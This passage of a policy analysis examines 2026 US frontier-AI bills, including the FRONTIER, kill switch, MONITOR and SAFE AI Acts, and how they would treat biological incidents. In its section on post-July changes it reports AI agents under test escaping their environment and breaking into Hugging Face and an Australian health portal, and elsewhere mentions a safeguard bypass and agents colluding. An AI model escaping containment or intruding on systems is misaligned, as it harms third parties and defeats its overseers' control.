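The main addition was the independent verification organization, a private body that the center would license. Every large developer would have to hire one. Under the Illinois law, an auditor reports on whether a company has followed its own framework. The verifiers would also judge whether the framework was good enough, which addressed one of the main complaints about SB 53.

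Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but with opponents in industry, civil society and organized labor. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the task, in a statement quoted in the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee.

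### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It dropped the sections on jobs, education and research, and the protection for whistleblowers. It kept the verifiers and added a power to suspend models. The sponsors have since revised the bill, so the details below describe the July version.

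A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The title is close to the one in S. 5616, although the Secretary would make the appointment without a Senate vote. The duties would depend on a developer's size, measured over the previous three years and including its affiliates:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
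- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would also have to register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

The spending test would cover a heavily funded company that has few customers so far, which California's revenue test might miss. But a developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply could stay in the lowest tier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them, so if a model trained with less computing turned out to be a serious biological risk, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

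The Under Secretary would have to issue regulations within 180 days setting minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks. None of the state laws has such a minimum. The other duties mostly follow state models, including New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's rules on auditors' independence. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, whereas the state laws cap fines per violation.

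### The weapons clause

The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53 but changes the kind of model assistance that counts. SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, while the FRONTIER Act covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon".

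The new test is easier to meet in one way, because the help no longer has to be expert-level. Modest advice could count if the attacker could not have found it elsewhere. "Development" may also be slightly broader than "creation", since it suggests the earlier stages of a project.

In another way, the test is harder to meet. A model that guides a beginner through published methods may be giving expert-level help, but its developer could argue that all of it was publicly available. California's exclusion for publicly accessible information also allows that argument. The July bill keeps the exclusion and adds the new test, so a prosecutor would have to address public availability twice.

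The phrase "assistance that is not publicly available" in the new wording also creates a loophole. If anyone could download another model that gave the same help, a developer could argue that the help was publicly available and that its own model therefore posed no catastrophic risk. This argument would become stronger as dangerous capabilities spread. California's exclusion avoids the problem because it applies only to sources "other than a foundation model". The drafters could close the loophole by repeating the words "from a source other than a foundation model".

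The clause affects the whole bill, because the frameworks, assessments, emergency orders and list of critical safety incidents all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The June draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" on that list. In July the sponsors replaced this with harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A user who got past a model's biological safeguards but hurt nobody would probably have triggered a report under the June text, but probably not under the July text.

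### Independent verification

A verifier would assess a very large developer continuously and report to the government at least every six months. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would examine models the company used only internally as well as those it sold. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example after a critical safety incident.

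Under the standard, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A verifier can therefore consider that a model may help develop vaccines as well as weapons. But a sufficiently useful model could pass despite a substantial biological risk, and reasonable people could disagree widely about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

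When a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill punishes developers that refuse access, fail to report or mislead the government, but it lists no penalty for a developer that truthfully reports that it will not make the correction. The developer must pass the verifier's opinion on to the Under Secretary. The public might not see it, because the developer has to publish only a redacted copy of the assessment, which the verifier completes before the developer responds. The government's main remedy for a refusal would be an emergency order, which requires a much more serious danger.

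### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's power would apply to developers of every size, including those too small to need a verifier.

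The process has two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk was too urgent for that, the order could take effect immediately. It would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order.

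To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order supported by written findings. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding on the current facts. Only the federal district court in Washington could hear a challenge to a final order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could block a provisional order before a final one replaced it.

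The Secretary could limit an order to certain users or purposes, such as barring a model from answering questions about pathogens while leaving the rest of the service running. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order provided otherwise, later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. Each violation could cost $10 million per day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would have limited effect on a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers.

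The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders in a crisis, when an administration might otherwise rely on emergency powers written for other purposes.

Unlike most of the bill, the emergency power has no start date and does not depend on new regulations, so the Secretary could use it the day the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The verifiers' work would begin still later, because very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first license was issued. If Congress passed the bill in response to an attack, the emergency power would be the only major new part that could affect the model involved.

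The Secretary would have to tell four congressional committees about a provisional order within three days, but would publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. Officials and the company might therefore know about a danger for weeks without the public knowing. There are good security reasons for this, but a provisional order would do little to focus public attention.

### The dispute over preemption

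In December 2025, President Trump called for a single national approach to AI in an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the question of whether to override state AI laws went to Congress.

The June draft would have overridden state and local laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. The override and the federal transparency rules would both have ended after three years. The draft would have preserved state laws on the use of AI, general laws and the right to sue under common law. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that Trahan had faced significant pushback over the idea before she released the draft.

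The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The July text also made the override permanent by removing the three-year limit.

Supporters of preemption point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would help China. The patchwork is still small. Three states have nearly identical laws, though these already differ on deadlines, audits and where to send reports.

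A better argument for preemption is that the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and it can restrict a model nationwide. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. Congress may also be unable to grant it without preemption, because a federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans who dislike regulation have little reason to vote for a new regulator unless it replaces the state ones. The Institute for Law & AI therefore argued for amending the June draft instead of rejecting it.

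Opponents reply that the states have passed laws and Congress has not. The states wrote most of the rules that the federal bill copies, all within ten months of one another. If Congress takes over the subject permanently, it will have to keep the rules up to date, which it failed to do for five years after it passed section 511. A future administration could also neglect to enforce the law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that some critics thought the June draft took away the states' most important power for safety, because it let them regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it.

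Under the July text, a state would lose its own rules but keep a way to enforce the federal ones. Its attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal law, although the US Attorney General could take over by bringing a case on the same violations.

The timing is harder to defend, because the preemption clause has no start date and would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to create the system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce duties that no federal rule had yet replaced. If an incident prompted Congress to pass the bill, the public could get fewer reports in the following months than before. Congress could avoid this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the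 federal duties begin.

The clause is also unclear about which laws it covers. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. California could argue that its existing duties are not new, whatever the sponsors' summary says. A ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, does not clearly concern disclosure, audits or reporting. On a literal reading, the bill would override the mild state laws that passed but allow the strict ones that governors refused. Developers would contest that reading, and a court might agree that a state ban conflicted with the federal system.

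### Tests that do not exist yet

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, has objected that there are no agreed tests for CBRN capability. This is a serious problem for any bill that makes a company's duties depend on what a model can do.

Biological capability is particularly hard to measure. It is fairly easy to test a model with written questions about virology, but a good score does not establish that a beginner could grow a virus with the model's help. To test that, researchers would have to put beginners in a laboratory, some with the model and some without, and have them work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous agents. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released a newer model by the time it ends. S. 5616 would have depended on this kind of comparison, because its baseline was what a person could do without a frontier model.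 The bill gave the government one year to design the test.

Under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, an organization applying for a license as a verifier would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would grant the license only if it found every element of the plan adequate for each category of catastrophic risk, so an applicant would need a credible way to assess whether a model could help with CBRN weapons. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision. A verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its license.

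Licensing verifiers has advantages over fixing a test in law. Several organizations could try different methods, and the better methods could spread without an act of Congress. A verifier could also hire a specialist biosecurity laboratory for part of the work. But the government would still need a way to recognize an adequate test, and experts have not agreed on what makes a test adequate. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so they would have a reason to prefer the one with the easiest test. The threat of losing a license would discourage lax testing only if officials could tell that a test was lax.

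The July bill made the problem slightly worse by dropping the words about each category of risk. A verifier's plan would still have to be adequate overall, but the text no longer expressly requires it to be adequate for CBRN weapons. Emergency orders depend less on agreed tests. The Secretary could issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, and would have to prepare one before making a final finding only if the department had already published methods for doing so. After an attack, the Secretary could rely on evidence from the investigation, such as the attacker's conversations with the model.

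## How the federal bills changed after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and it emerged that OpenAI's models were responsible, including an unreleased one.

The break-in is the closest available test of how an AI incident affects pending bills. It meets most of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event: it was sudden and unusual, it suggested that worse could follow, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet once the victim spoke. It differs from a biological incident mainly in who could be blamed. No human attacker was behind the agents, so attention went straight to the developer. After a biological attack, attention would also go to the attacker, the DNA supplier and perhaps a laboratory.

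### The kill switch bill

On July 23, the day Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without the switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for breaking an emergency order.

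The bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decide its hardest questions, namely which companies, models and incidents it covers. Delegating them is a quick way to write a bill, and it also kept the text focused on the recent break-in. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to that incident, and Lieu spoke of AI systems that "go rogue".

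The idea was at least two years old. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law yet guaranteed that ability. Kingdon's account predicts this kind of sequence, in which advocates attach a familiar proposal to a new problem within days.

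The bill fits a biological incident less well. A model that explains to a user how to grow a pathogen may be fully under its developer's control, so "loss of control" would not describe the failure. The department could still act if CISA's rules covered that kind of emergency, but CISA's expertise is in computer networks. Congress could fix this by naming CBRN weapons in the bill.

### September in the Senate

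Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, canceled a markup planned for before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. As a result, there was no committee vote in the weeks after the break-in, when a bill might have moved fastest.

Activity picked up in September. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported the terms that two Senate aides and others described to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing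 catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how far the government's power should go.

A duty of care resembles the "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 and would leave developers just as unsure what a court would accept.

Cruz wrote on X that the three senators were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, although their bill had gathered support after a computer break-in. His description suggests that he, a Republican chairman, still thought agreement was easiest on CBRN weapons. Romney's 2024 bill had a similar focus and was limited to CBRN and cyber risks.

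The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which many of the groups that wanted a strong bill opposed. On September 16, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Thune and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, to let states go beyond whatever Congress required. The signatories, who included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, also asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits.

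Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their bill, on testing at the Energy Department, had the advantage of having been written in 2025. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a kill switch bill in the Senate, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these three proposals. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules days earlier.

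The House had a similar backlog. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Committees were evidently willing to act on AI, but the bills were delayed at the next stage, where the majority's leaders decide what to schedule.

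In September 2026, senators of both parties, the largest companies and their critics all wanted legislation, but their proposals ranged from a shutdown switch to a ban on a whole class of systems. The three negotiators with the most power over the Senate's agenda had not published the text of a bill. This fits well with Kingdon's explanation that some policy windows close because no single alternative emerges.

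### Anthropic's draft and the elections

On October 16, Politico published another bill, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

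The requirement to go to court first is the most important difference from the original FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model at once and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's bill, the model would have stayed available while the government gathered its evidence and a judge considered it. A company has good reason to want that protection, because a mistaken order could be very costly. During a biological emergency, however, even a few more days of access could matter, and some of the evidence might be classified or still held by investigators.

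Companies often write bills for sympathetic members of Congress to introduce. Publishing this one probably made it harder to find a sponsor, because the sponsor would have to defend it as Anthropic's bill.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Thune will then no longer decide what reaches the Senate floor, and Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship, so two of the three September negotiators will have much less power over the result. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's ranking member, is next in line to chair it. By early October she had outlined six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The principles are not a bill, but since she has published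 them, she would be more likely as chair to hold a markup than Cruz, who just canceled one.

The elections did not remove the other obstacles, which are the Senate's 60-vote threshold and President Trump's veto.

### Causes other than the break-in

Much of the movement that followed the break-in had started earlier. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. He saw the change most clearly among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

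States were also pushing Congress. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls it probably no coincidence that the Great American AI Act draft came out so soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315. The draft's sponsors then spent seven weeks turning part of it into the FRONTIER Act. The text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website is stamped July 22, about a week after Hugging Face's announcement. One supporter mentioned the break-in when the sponsors introduced the bill, according to Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases. But nearly all the drafting must have been complete by then.

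In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to that statement. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

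The coalition's September letter cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as well as the summer's incidents. Another OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public health care system, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). On September 13, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, responded in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) to a week of "news and warnings" about AI. He mentioned developers losing control of colluding agents but relied at least as much on what experts and executives were saying.

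These overlapping causes make it impossible to measure the effect of the break-in alone, just as September 11 makes it hard to isolate the effect of the anthrax letters. The break-in's clearest contribution was to give legislators who worried about loss of control a real example to cite, instead of only laboratory tests and predictions. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, could then point out that companies wrote their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". Trahan, too, began urging Congress to act "before the next major incident", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

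The change on preemption probably owes more to the elections. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steinhauser objected at the time, saying a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The original FRONTIER Act still overrode state laws on three subjects, and the Senate negotiators still wanted an override in September, two months after the break-in. The major proposals that keep stronger state laws in force appeared only in November and December, when Democrats knew they would soon control both chambers and had less need to give up state laws in exchange for Republican support.

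### What the executive branch did

The executive branch had also begun to act in June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic attributed the decision to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

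The government had taken two leading models off the market with a power that Congress created for other purposes. The original FRONTIER Act would have limited such uses of existing powers.

The president signed Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft. Participation is voluntary. A policy memo published by FAS explains how the system works:

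1. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, in consultation with other officials.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the classified threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

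The benchmarks measure hacking ability, so a model's danger in biology would not make it a covered model if it was unremarkable at hacking. The order is narrower here than President Biden's 2023 order, which covered CBRN weapons.

The memo mainly objects that the NSA both helps write the benchmarks and makes the final decision on which models meet them, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Developers cannot see the tests or check that officials apply them equally to every company, which gives them a reason to stay out of a voluntary program. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, and suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year. Because these centers take no money from AI developers, the arrangement would avoid a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which developers choose and pay their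 verifiers. It would not reduce the secrecy, though, since the centers would report to the same agencies.

In practice, the Trump administration has gone further than the order's text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Because of the June export controls, a developer might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

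By early December the White House had also turned to outside auditing. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. That deadline is a year before the audit requirement in Illinois takes effect, and far sooner than any bill in Congress could require an audit.

These measures could make legislation more or less likely. Officials who can already delay a release or demand an audit may see little need for a statute, and Congress may move on as it did after the laboratory accidents of 2014. But auditors hired for the December deadline will have experience by the time Congress votes, and companies that already submit to review will find it harder to argue that review is unworkable. Companies that have paid for audits may also prefer a law that binds their competitors.

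### Three proposals in late 2026

By December 4, three proposals had replaced the July bill as the most serious texts on frontier AI. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

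| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Publication | Summary on November 19 | December 3 | Outline on November 19, discussion draft in early December |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
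| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |

#### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her revised bill on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is the mildest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It keeps the independent verification organizations that she and Obernolte first proposed in June.

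Two changes matter most for the new bill's chances. It no longer preempts stronger state laws, which removes the main objection from safety groups and states, but it has also lost its Republican sponsors. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan has said they are still talking. The two changes are hard to separate because preemption was much of what Obernolte had wanted from a bill, and a version that wins him back may have to restore some of it.

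If the revised bill keeps the July wording on weapons help that is "not publicly available", it also keeps the loophole for help that a rival model already offers. It would be better to close that loophole before a biological incident occurs.

The July text was also weak on the office that would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the bill established the new Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. A regulator that has to hire its first employees while writing all its rules within 180 days could easily finish late, as the health department did in 1996 with a much smaller set of rules on pathogens.

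#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a package on frontier development, according to Targeted News Service. In his September post, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said legislation was needed to require them everywhere.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models. The original FRONTIER Act allowed a release unless officials had found an imminent catastrophic risk, so a company could release a model while officials were still undecided. Under the MONITOR Act, an unresolved question about biological weapons would block the release until it was resolved.

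That rule is the bill's main strength if the danger is serious, but otherwise its main drawback. An approval system would have to rely on imperfect tests of biological capability, and officials who feared blame for an attack might hold back useful models on weak evidence. Without an approval requirement, dangerous models would get through the same tests. The case for licensing is stronger for biology than for most other subjects, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and an epidemic could spread far beyond the first victims.

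The bill has an unusual political advantage because the administration already practices something similar. Republicans who have accepted informal approval by the White House would find it awkward to call approval by statute unthinkable. But Schiff may be poorly placed to make that argument to the president, because he led the prosecution in Trump's first impeachment trial.

#### The SAFE AI Act

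Hashim and colleagues consider the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Jacobs, Maloy (Utah) and Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them to the public. Testing before internal use matters because one of the models involved in the July break-in was unreleased. The government would also set safety standards that models had to meet, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials would judge the models directly instead of reviewing a private verifier's report. They would need many more skilled staff, and would compete for them with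 the companies they inspected.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is a nearly perfect example of such a third party. The rule applies less clearly to a biological attack, because a person releases the pathogen after the model has only given advice. Victims could argue that giving the advice was an unintended action by the model, but a developer would contest that. Victims might have a better claim under ordinary negligence law.

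The most novel provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into developing them. The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The provision addresses the concern behind *Pacing the Frontier* more directly than it addresses the break-in, but it could still slow the arrival of new biological capabilities.

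The three sponsors explained the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs spoke of models that hack other companies and of threats to infrastructure and national security. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy emphasized clear rules for companies and Utah's ability to keep its own safeguards. None of them mentioned biological or other CBRN weapons. A standard for "unacceptably dangerous" models could easily cover help with a pathogen, but after July the sponsors evidently found escaped AI agents a more persuasive example.

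Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in the spring of 2027, the main requirements would begin in the autumn of 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. However, the government would have to write standards and recruit evaluators before it could enforce those requirements. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, as it would have under the original FRONTIER Act.

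### Five months without a statute

The break-in made stronger bills possible, or at least easier to propose. In July, the leading bill would have allowed any release that did not pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden much of what the states had done. By December, members of Congress had drafted bills that would require approval before release, put government evaluators inside companies and leave stronger state laws in force. But none of the bills drafted in response to the break-in had become law.

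The FRONTIER Act had a finished text, sponsors from both parties and a major incident in the news on the day it was introduced. Instead of passing it, members used the attention to write stronger legislation, and the bill's Democratic sponsor replaced it. A major incident therefore does not necessarily carry the nearest waiting bill into law. It can make the existing draft look inadequate, particularly to people who had accepted it as a compromise.

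This is partly because Congress had no federal law on frontier models to extend, whereas it had extended existing statutes after the earlier biological incidents. Every proposal had to settle from the beginning who would regulate, who would test and what would happen to state law. The September talks were stuck on these questions.

It is also too early to call the test a failure, since Congress took most of a year to pass each of the 1996 controls on pathogens and the Bioterrorism Act. The current bills will lapse in January, but their sponsors can reintroduce them within days, in a Congress their party controls. Whether the break-in still influences Congress by then may depend on how much attention has shifted to other issues. In the first week of December, members of both parties were already focusing their AI hearings on Nvidia's chief executive and the diversion of his company's chips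 to China.

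## Which biological incidents the texts would cover

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would plainly cover a biological attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people after a frontier model from a large American developer gave the attacker expert help that no other source offers. A real incident could easily differ in the number of people hurt, the source of the help or the kind of model. Each of the five invented cases below changes one of these.

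The state results are based on California's SB 53, and the federal results on the July text of the FRONTIER Act. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. None of the state laws provides for emergency orders. The table includes serious illness on the assumption that it counts as "serious injury", a term the FRONTIER Act does not define.

| Case | Catastrophic risk? | Incident report due? | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act? | Penalty for the developer? |
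|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plot stopped, nobody hurt | Yes, if success could foreseeably have hurt more than 50 | No | Possible | Only for breaking another duty, such as following its own framework |
| B. 20 people ill | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not | Possible | Only for breaking another duty |
| C. 60 seriously ill, help also available online | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unlikely |
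| D. 60 seriously ill, help from a specialized biology model | No | No | No | No |
| E. 60 seriously ill, help from a foreign model with downloadable weights | Yes under state law, open to dispute under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, if the risk counts and the developer learns of the attack | Possible, but copies would survive | Possible, but hard to collect |

### Risk and harm

Coverage depends largely on whether a clause applies to a risk or to harm already done. Catastrophic risk refers to possible future harm, so a model can pose one for years without anyone getting hurt. Safety frameworks, risk assessments and emergency orders are all based on that risk, so they can apply before an attack.

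Incident reports mostly work differently, because the trigger that fits a weapons case requires that someone has already suffered harm. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, that trigger is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and SB 53 has an equivalent.

A rule based on risk can prevent an attack, but it requires a forecast, which the state laws leave to the developer. A trigger based on harm brings a report only after the attack, but it produces few false alarms and is easier to apply, since courts are better at counting casualties than at judging probabilities.

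### A plot stopped with nobody hurt

Suppose that, before anyone falls ill, police arrest someone who used a frontier model to plan a biological release. If the plan could foreseeably have hurt more than 50 people, the arrest is good evidence that the model posed a catastrophic risk. But the developer has no critical safety incident to report, because no harm has resulted.

The FRONTIER Act has three other triggers: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that none of these requires harm. But they all concern a developer's control over its model, and here the developer kept control throughout while a customer misused the service. A developer would therefore have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours even if it caused no harm, but would not have to report a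 biological plot that police stopped the day before the planned release of the agent.

The bill's other reporting duties would reveal the plot only by chance. Large developers must send the government a summary of their risk assessments about every three months, but it has to cover only models they use internally. The duty to alert the police within 24 hours applies only to critical safety incidents. A developer's next transparency report would have to include any new assessment of catastrophic risk, but the developer could redact parts of it. That report also might not appear until the developer released its next model.

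The independent verifier offers the best chance of the government learning about the plot. If the plot led a verifier to reverse an earlier finding that the developer was managing the risk adequately, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days. This route covers only the very largest developers, and it depends on the verifier hearing about the plot. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially under the bill, but they must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and the government need not review their reports.

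The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order, because that power depends on risk. Read literally, "present or impending" in the bill covers a present risk of a future attack, even if the plotter is in jail, as long as other users could get the same help from the model. A court might give the word "imminent" more weight. The Secretary could also base an order's terms on particular safeguards, for example by suspending the model until its developer installed a specified filter. If the developer fixed the fault first, the Secretary would have no ground for an order.

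So the July text would let the Secretary act on a near-miss but would not ensure that the Secretary heard of one. The annual incident report to Congress would also leave out near-misses, because it covers only critical safety incidents. SB 1047 and the June draft of the Great American AI Act came closer to filling this gap, because both would have required reports of some safeguard failures that hurt nobody.

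### Twenty people ill

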